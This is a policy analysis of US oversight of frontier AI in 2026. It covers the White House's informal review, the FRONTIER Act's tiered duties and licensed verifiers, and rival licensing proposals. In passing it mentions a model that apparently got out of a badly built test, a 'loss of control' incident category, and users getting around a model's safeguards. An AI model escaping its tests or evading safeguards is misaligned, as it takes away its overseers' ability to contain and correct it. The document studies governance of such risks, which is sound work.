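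In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. An official described this as "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to US organisations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which would fit the policy if US officials had tested it first. The policy may protect American systems, but it can also deprive the public of an independent check by one of the few government bodies experienced in testing frontier models.

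Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone on November 9. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own verification programmes, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the customers include firms abroad. This looks looser than in June, when the government decided who could have Mythos 5, but officials may still be clearing names privately. The withheld messages stop on September 17, two days after Protect Democracy and the government agreed on the scope of the request, so they don't cover later events. The Joint Commitment that developers signed at the White House in September did not create a legal duty to submit models.

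### The review as an approval tier

The federal review is formally a voluntary notification process, but in June and July it worked more like a fast track without the fixed rules that fast tracks normally have.

| | Under the executive order | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | The NSA Director | The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models; the administration asked OpenAI to limit its release |
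| Criteria | A classified cybersecurity test | None published |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, but no deadline for a decision | Fable 5 was offline for 19 days; GPT-5.6 was in preview for 13 |
| Reasons | None required | No details in the letter to Anthropic |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Private negotiation |

The lack of an appeal matters most when the government uses compulsory powers. A company can in theory decline a voluntary review, but it must obey an export control order. In 2018, Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

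In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and state its reasons. The time limit would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by not answering. It would also let a dangerous model through if the testers were overloaded, as the single engineer handling Gulf drilling permits was. That mistake would be hardest to correct if the model's weights were published, so a missed deadline should never count as permission to publish them.

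### Published thresholds and discretion

The government can keep its tests secret and still publish the criteria for who must take them. De Mooy points out that US export rules have for decades published the encryption strength and chip performance that trigger controls, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. AI laws in California and Europe similarly set a public threshold for training compute. Published criteria let developers work out before training whether the rules will apply, and let outsiders see whether officials treat similar companies alike.

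A published compute threshold is easier to avoid than the NSA's test. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25, then use a small amount of extra training to make it much better at hacking. The model would fall below the threshold, but the NSA's test might still cover it. Under the test, however, a developer may not learn that its model is covered until it has already paid to build it.

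Neither method would have settled the Fable case, which was about a safeguard that users could get around. Anthropic has proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. A developer shouldn't write the scale used to judge its own case, but a government could adopt and publish a similar one.

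De Mooy's suggestion of a public screen followed by classified tests seems the best combination. Officials would also need the power to call in a model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can, and would have to give written reasons to limit favouritism.

### The government's case

Officials can point out that OpenAI waited less than two weeks for a general release, whereas even the shortened nuclear reviews allow 18 months. Trump preferred an informal process to a new licensing agency partly because he worried about competition with China.

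Secrecy is easier to justify for cybersecurity than for drugs or aircraft. A published test would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. A commentary in Semafor argues that the real use of early access is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive tools, which it would naturally keep private. The government also says it compiled the lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. These are good reasons to withhold test questions and customer names, but much weaker reasons to hide the time limit, the grounds for extending it or the way to challenge a decision.

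The law also limits what a president can do alone. Before the order, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that it was unclear what authority would allow mandatory vetting, but it thought existing powers allowed voluntary testing by CAISI. Without a new statute, a voluntary framework was therefore the obvious choice. The administration's use of export controls just after announcing the framework made it look much less voluntary.

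### Objections from left and right

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress worries mainly about who holds the power. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need to restrict a dangerous model. But it fears that Trump could secretly reward allies and punish critics, for instance by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February.

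The evidence that the June shutdown was retaliation is mixed. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding, and OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute, also had to limit its release. But because the government didn't publish its reasons, neither side could show whether the order was biased.

Londoño (2026) writes for the Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse than an "FDA for AI"* that drug-style approval would be a bad way to govern a fast-moving technology. But Londoño argues that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, and companies can see its reasons and contest them. Under the White House's process, nobody knows what made Fable too dangerous or what made it safe enough. Londoño also stresses the harm to businesses around the world that relied on the model and lost it without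 warning.

Cato and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the informal process with a statute that lets courts review restrictions, but they would disagree about how much the statute should cover. Cato wants rules that apply only to significant risks and leave most development to industry. The Center for American Progress wants broader oversight of frontier models and a temporary power to restrict them. It regards the FRONTIER Act, which includes emergency orders, as an early attempt at such a law.

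## The FRONTIER Act: oversight that rises with a developer's size

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the main bill that would put federal oversight of frontier models into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would leave release decisions to the companies but give them more duties as they grow. The largest would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge their safety measures, and the Commerce Secretary could halt a model that poses an immediate danger.

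### The three tiers

The table follows the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer must pass both thresholds to move up a tier, and each tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs | Added duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each release; report serious incidents | None |
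| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; report risks from internal use every three months | Yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Respond to the verifier's findings | Licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months |

The transparency report describes the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines on the same scale as California's law. But it only has to list assessments the developer made under its safety framework. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they could publish a complete report with no risk assessment.

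The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and alert law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Reportable incidents include "loss of control" of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that a model that got out of a badly built test was never out of control. Fines can reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

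Registration is the closest the bill comes to a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing one. Those officials would work for a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint.

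### Compliance and adequacy

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. For example, a framework might promise extra safeguards if a model raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon by 50 percentage points. If the auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests, got a result of 45 and acted accordingly, the developer passes. The licensed verifier also has to judge whether 50 was a sensible limit and whether the tests were good enough to trust the result of 45. An auditor who checked only compliance would have passed the dam at Brumadinho, because TÜV SÜD had adopted a minimum that the dam could meet.

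Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework written in general terms. An auditor would find little in it to check. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year.

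The verifier judges adequacy against the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This could be a very permissive test. If a model's expected benefits are worth $10 billion and it has a 1 in 20 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits, or whether it matters that different people receive the benefits and bear the risk. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for assessments, and would have to settle these questions in them.

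### How the verifiers would work

After each assessment, the bill sets a short timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

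The verifier must file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information invalidates an earlier finding. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, whereas Boeing's representatives had no such direct channel to the FAA.

The bill is less clear about what happens if a developer refuses to fix a problem. Bullock objected that under an earlier draft, a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the recommendations. The bill now requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. But its penalty provisions for very large developers list failures to hire a verifier, give it access, respond or publish, and not failures to fix problems. Bullock notes that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague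 statutes, so Congress should write this duty into the bill.

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only if every element of the plan is adequate. Detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding would come later. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent.

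The developer would still choose its verifier, and nothing in the bill stops it from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The bill bans yearly auditors from having financial ties or charging fees that depend on the result, but it leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market. Competition may well produce better tests, but Bullock warns that auditors paid by AI companies will by default compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The EU avoids this in a few cases by having the Commission assign the assessor.

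The threat of losing a licence is supposed to push the other way. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete or if it breaks its other duties. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified fails the safety standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make.

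That last ground gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but a dangerous model, like the new reactors, could easily run for years without an accident that reveals the danger. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would need to do so regularly to catch lenient verifiers.

Victims could do little to hold a careless verifier to account. A licensed verifier is immune from claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the bill and the regulations cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill gives developers no similar immunity. There is a case for protecting verifiers to some extent, since a catastrophe could cost far more than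 any verifier is worth and few organisations might otherwise apply. A cap on damages would also solve that problem, while leaving verifiers with something to lose.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular users or uses. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

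The Secretary may begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, and may skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years.

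These rules would have prevented much of the confusion over Fable 5 in June. The Commerce Department would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and to send Congress a copy within three days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an order under these rules would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill explicitly applies this limit to the president.

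The protections would still have been slow to help Anthropic. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide after a hearing request, and Fable 5 was offline for 19. Courts couldn't review the order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Asking the Secretary to rescind the order would be quicker, since the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The ban on other restrictions also depends on the government's motive. An administration that restricted a model on vaguer national security grounds, or gave no reason at all, could argue that the ban didn't apply.

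### Three developers

Suppose three companies train new models after the bill takes full effect.

The first developer earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI over three years, so it is in the top tier. Its verifier files a report in January. In March the developer releases a more capable model and publishes the transparency report the same day. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the verifier's next regular report isn't due until July. In April the verifier discovers that users can easily get around the model's safeguards. It alerts the Under Secretary within a week, but the model can stay on sale during the three weeks the developer has to respond, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order. An order would come too late if the developer had published the model's weights. The bill treats publishing the weights as a substantial modification, but only requires a new transparency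 report, which can again appear on the same day.

The second is a research laboratory with rich investors. It spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million, so it falls $10 million short of the revenue threshold for the middle tier. Its model may be the most capable in the world, yet the laboratory needs no framework, auditor or verifier. It doesn't need a transparency report either, because it uses the model only for its own research. Its one routine duty is to report serious incidents. The Secretary could restrict its internal use of the model but might not learn of a danger until something had gone wrong.

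The third is a biology company with 20 employees. It downloads an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it on data about viruses. The resulting model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, but it isn't a frontier model because its training total is only 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The company has no obligations under the bill, and the Secretary can't issue an emergency order against it. If the company had started from an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the original training would have counted toward the total, and the company would probably have owed a transparency report, even if the resulting model was no more dangerous.

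The tiers are practical because officials can check compute and spending more easily than they can measure danger, a company with 20 employees could hardly afford a permanent verifier, and the largest developers usually have the most capable models. Obernolte defends the bill as focusing "on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and the laboratory in the second example escapes most of the bill because it sells almost nothing. A simple remedy would be to let officials move a developer into a higher tier when tests show that its model is dangerous, much as the European Commission can classify a model below its compute threshold.

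The Under Secretary could not do this, and could not lower the thresholds either, because the bill permits only increases. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The power to raise thresholds is also useful, since a fixed number will eventually cover ordinary models that nobody worries about, but officials need to be able to lower them too.

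### State laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. In its summary, Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

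The ban has no expiry date and would take effect before the federal requirements replacing state laws were ready. States would lose their powers on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The deadline for the largest developers would be a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on the work. If officials used their full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that deadline would fall at least a year and a half after enactment, and it might never come if nobody qualified. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, wants to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

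The ban may also apply to companies that the federal duties don't cover. Its clause on incident reporting refers to "an AI model", not only to frontier models. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring the small biology company to report the theft of its model, even though no federal rule would require a report. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since its heading mentions only frontier AI.

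Industry groups want one national standard because, they say, differing state rules are costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of how much would be saved by replacing a few frontier laws that bind only the biggest developers.

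Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told a December 1 panel he would rather have Congress match the strongest state protections. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the bill's predecessor, and his objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date.

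### From the Great American AI Act to December 2026

The FRONTIER Act's predecessor was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It also covered research, cybersecurity and education. The draft would have made CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a regulator with $100 million a year and blocked every state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

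Critics mostly attacked the pre-emption clause. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed. But he believed it would do more harm than good because it would also block child safety laws and future state laws on unforeseen risks. He said that replacing only the state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal rules would be "a very reasonable compromise".

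H.R. 9925 comes close to that compromise. According to another statement from Trahan's office, carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the pre-emption during seven weeks of consultation. They also added the emergency orders but dropped the $100 million a year and the protection for whistleblowers. Bullock had considered that protection weak, since it covered only employees who reported violations of federal law. California's broader protection would probably survive, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas closed to the states.

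King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That is a good reason to prefer the bill to a fixed list of tests, which would soon be out of date. But it also means much of the bill's value depends on regulations that don't exist yet, and on an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary can remove at will.

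Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Then the Democrats won the House, and on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. By November 29 she had not released the full text.

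Rival bills had not passed either. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined another House proposal. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

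## Other proposals, and the arguments for and against a light route

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check AI developers, but not the models. The idea of licensing the models is about three years older. Companies, advocacy groups and members of Congress have since published rival designs that differ mainly in who may refuse a release and what happens if the authority doesn't answer in time.

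### Where the idea of licensing models came from

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that regulation was needed because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. They recommended safety standards and registration, with licences as one possible means of enforcement.

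Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned this into a design in which a developer would need approval before a very large training run and again before deployment.

Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful about approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval works for drugs because the law can define the product and require experiments on it. An approved drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but customers can connect an approved model to new tools or retrain it. They also pointed out that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. They did not reject approval, but thought regulators should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

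The alternative of licensing the checkers dates to 2019, when Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". Companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses.

### The rival designs

| Proposal | Who decides which models the rules cover | Who checks | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policymakers, for the most capable models only | CAISI, the government's AI testing centre | Only the developer |
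| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Congress, by computing power and company size | A government agency or private testers it licenses | The government, for four kinds of risk |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Congress, by computing power and spending; a regulator adjusts the threshold | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | The government, subject to the courts |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA in effect, unless it misses its deadline |
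| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, by hazard level | Federal examiners stationed inside companies | Not stated |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department | The department |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, is much milder than the licence Altman described in 2023. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise, and would recommend safeguards. It could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

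Publication would put some pressure on developers, since a company that ignored a warning would have trouble justifying that to customers and courts. But it would not prevent a developer from ignoring the warning, and the developers most willing to do so are the ones that most need to be stopped.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would review models for 30 days and exempt start-ups. Pooled funding is better than letting each developer hire its own auditor, because no single company can threaten to take its business elsewhere. But the companies funding the body still share an interest in lenient rules.

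*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would assess each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism. The comparison with aviation is inexact, because a new airliner cannot fly until the FAA approves it, while under Amodei's scheme a model could be released unless the government blocked it.

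Amodei's outline of November 30 goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would place independent evaluators inside the companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could easily game a required risk report, and that Anthropic already writes one document for the law and another "for real".

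ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* has the most detailed answer to that problem. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and could never lower the level of safety those standards require. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was sufficient, development or deployment would stop until they settled it.

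ARI also tries to keep private verifiers independent. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. Officials could then investigate any marked difference between the two, whereas the auditors of Vale's dam did not face a comparable check.

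In Congress, the closest proposal to full approval with a deadline is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. As in OpenAI's plan, it could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline.

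Senate negotiators were also working on a bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that month that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

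*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, each with required safeguards. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do in banks. The proposal doesn't say whether an examiner could stop a release.

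Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go furthest. Their bill would make companies suspend advanced AI work until a new department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban "superintelligence". Violators could face decades in prison. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence. That is much harder than judging whether one model has passed one test. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January 2027.

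These camps divide differently over state law. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state frontier laws, as does Londoño (2026) in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a reply to Cantwell for the Cato Institute. Amodei and ARI want minimum federal standards that states can exceed, as do the groups behind a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI co-signed (2026) with Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

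### Lighter paths within the proposals

None of these designs treats every model alike. OpenAI would let developers update a model without a new evaluation unless the update crossed a threshold, which it doesn't specify. The American AI Security Act requires a new review only after a substantial modification. ARI relies on continuous examination instead, so officials can look at an update even if it isn't major.

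The proposals lighten the rules for smaller firms mostly by exempting them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's June essay, would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). ARI would set the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $100 million in training spending over the past year.

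The rich laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned only $40 million would avoid most of the FRONTIER Act, because that bill requires both high spending and high revenue. It would fall under Anthropic's rules, which require only one or the other, and probably under ARI's. A start-up exemption like Hassabis's could still exclude it, depending on how the body defined a start-up. The 20-person company that retrains an open model on virus data would fall outside both Anthropic's and ARI's rules. Only a rule based on what the model can do would cover it, and ARI wants its regulator to adopt one eventually.

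Neither OpenAI nor ARI proposes lighter review as a reward for a good record. This seems right for catastrophic risks, since even a careless developer will usually have no catastrophe to report. A better basis would be things that happen often enough to measure, such as whether a developer reported incidents on time and whether officials got the same results when they repeated its tests. Boeing had a long safety record when the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX certification work to it, but past enforcement actions against the company would have been a better guide.

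### Scarce reviewers and immature tests

The most practical argument for a light route is that few people can review a frontier model. ARI acknowledges that no healthy market of private verifiers exists, and Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. If a rule requires approval from an office that has no time to read the evidence, the office will either delay approvals or grant them without proper review.

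The usual solution to slow reviews is to let the developer proceed if the deadline passes, but this makes the strength of the review depend on the agency's budget. Suppose the agency can finish 24 evaluations a year and developers submit 36 models. A third of the models would be released without a completed evaluation, and Congress could increase that share just by cutting the agency's funding. A missed deadline could instead allow a limited release to vetted customers, as in the GPT-5.6 preview. The developer would then earn some revenue while it waited, and the agency would still have to reach a decision.

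ARI answers the scarcity argument by saying that the problem is the number of cases more than a lack of competence. Its rules would cover only a handful of companies, so the government could start with those and add private verifiers as the number of cases grew. This argument is persuasive as long as the rules cover only a few companies.

Critics of approval also argue that the tests are too immature to justify delaying anyone. Amodei made a similar argument about 2023 and 2024, when he feared that early laws would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to list them in a statute, but it is a weak argument for letting developers approve themselves, because they would rely on the same tests and would also decide what to do when a result was ambiguous.

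### Delay, smaller rivals and China

Delaying a model's release can be expensive. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to its developer's revenue, a 30-day review would cost the developer about $410 million in sales. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the review is worth it only if it lowers the chance of one by at least about 0.4 percentage points.

In the first section's example, 1 submission in 1,000 was dangerous, and full review caught 30 percentage points more of the dangerous ones than light review. Full review therefore lowers the chance that a submission is dangerous and gets approved by only 0.03 percentage points, which doesn't justify the delay on those figures. The delay would be worthwhile if about 1 model in 70 were dangerous, or if the catastrophe would cost about 14 times as much. Nobody knows how likely a model is to be dangerous. Amodei said last year that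 there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but that is a guess about AI as a whole rather than a single release.

This calculation supports full review for a few models that are unusually likely to be dangerous. It also suggests that officials should test models alongside the developer, so that most of the 30 days overlap with work the developer would do anyway.

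Fixed compliance costs also fall hardest on smaller companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would pay 4 percent of it and one with $50 billion only 0.04 percent. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that large developers welcome the rules, especially since OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind have all proposed rules that would apply to their own companies. High size thresholds are the best answer to this problem, and the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic and ARI all use them. They protect start-ups but can still hurt a mid-sized company that has just crossed the threshold.

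President Trump's main objection to strict rules is that China might catch up. *After Mythos*, a policy paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A 30-day wait before release would use up at most about a seventh of that lead, and probably less, because the developer could keep using the model to build the next one during the wait.

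Amodei's 60 to 90 days, by contrast, would delay that internal work on purpose. One wait would use between a quarter and two-fifths of the lead. Three in a row would take six to nine months, which could be the whole lead if developers got nothing else done, but they would still have their older models and their staff. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that American companies have time to be careful, but he still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The argument about China is therefore strong against a long unilateral halt but weak against a short test before release.

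### Classifying capability in advance

A light route works only if someone can tell beforehand which models are safe enough for it. Nuclear officials can weigh plutonium, but there is no such direct measure of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Biosafety levels may be a closer comparison because they depend partly on expert judgement, but a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is working with. A developer may learn what its model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after customers have used it.

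*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer names in advance the test results that would show a model had crossed a biological weapons threshold. The company must instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm. This flexibility lets the company drop a test that has stopped working, but neither the company nor a regulator can know a model's classification until the company has made its argument.

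The paper proposes estimating expected harm instead. Analysts draw an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an attacker could take and how they depend on each other. They estimate how likely each outcome is if the attacker has the model's help, multiply each probability by the harm that outcome would cause, and add up the results.

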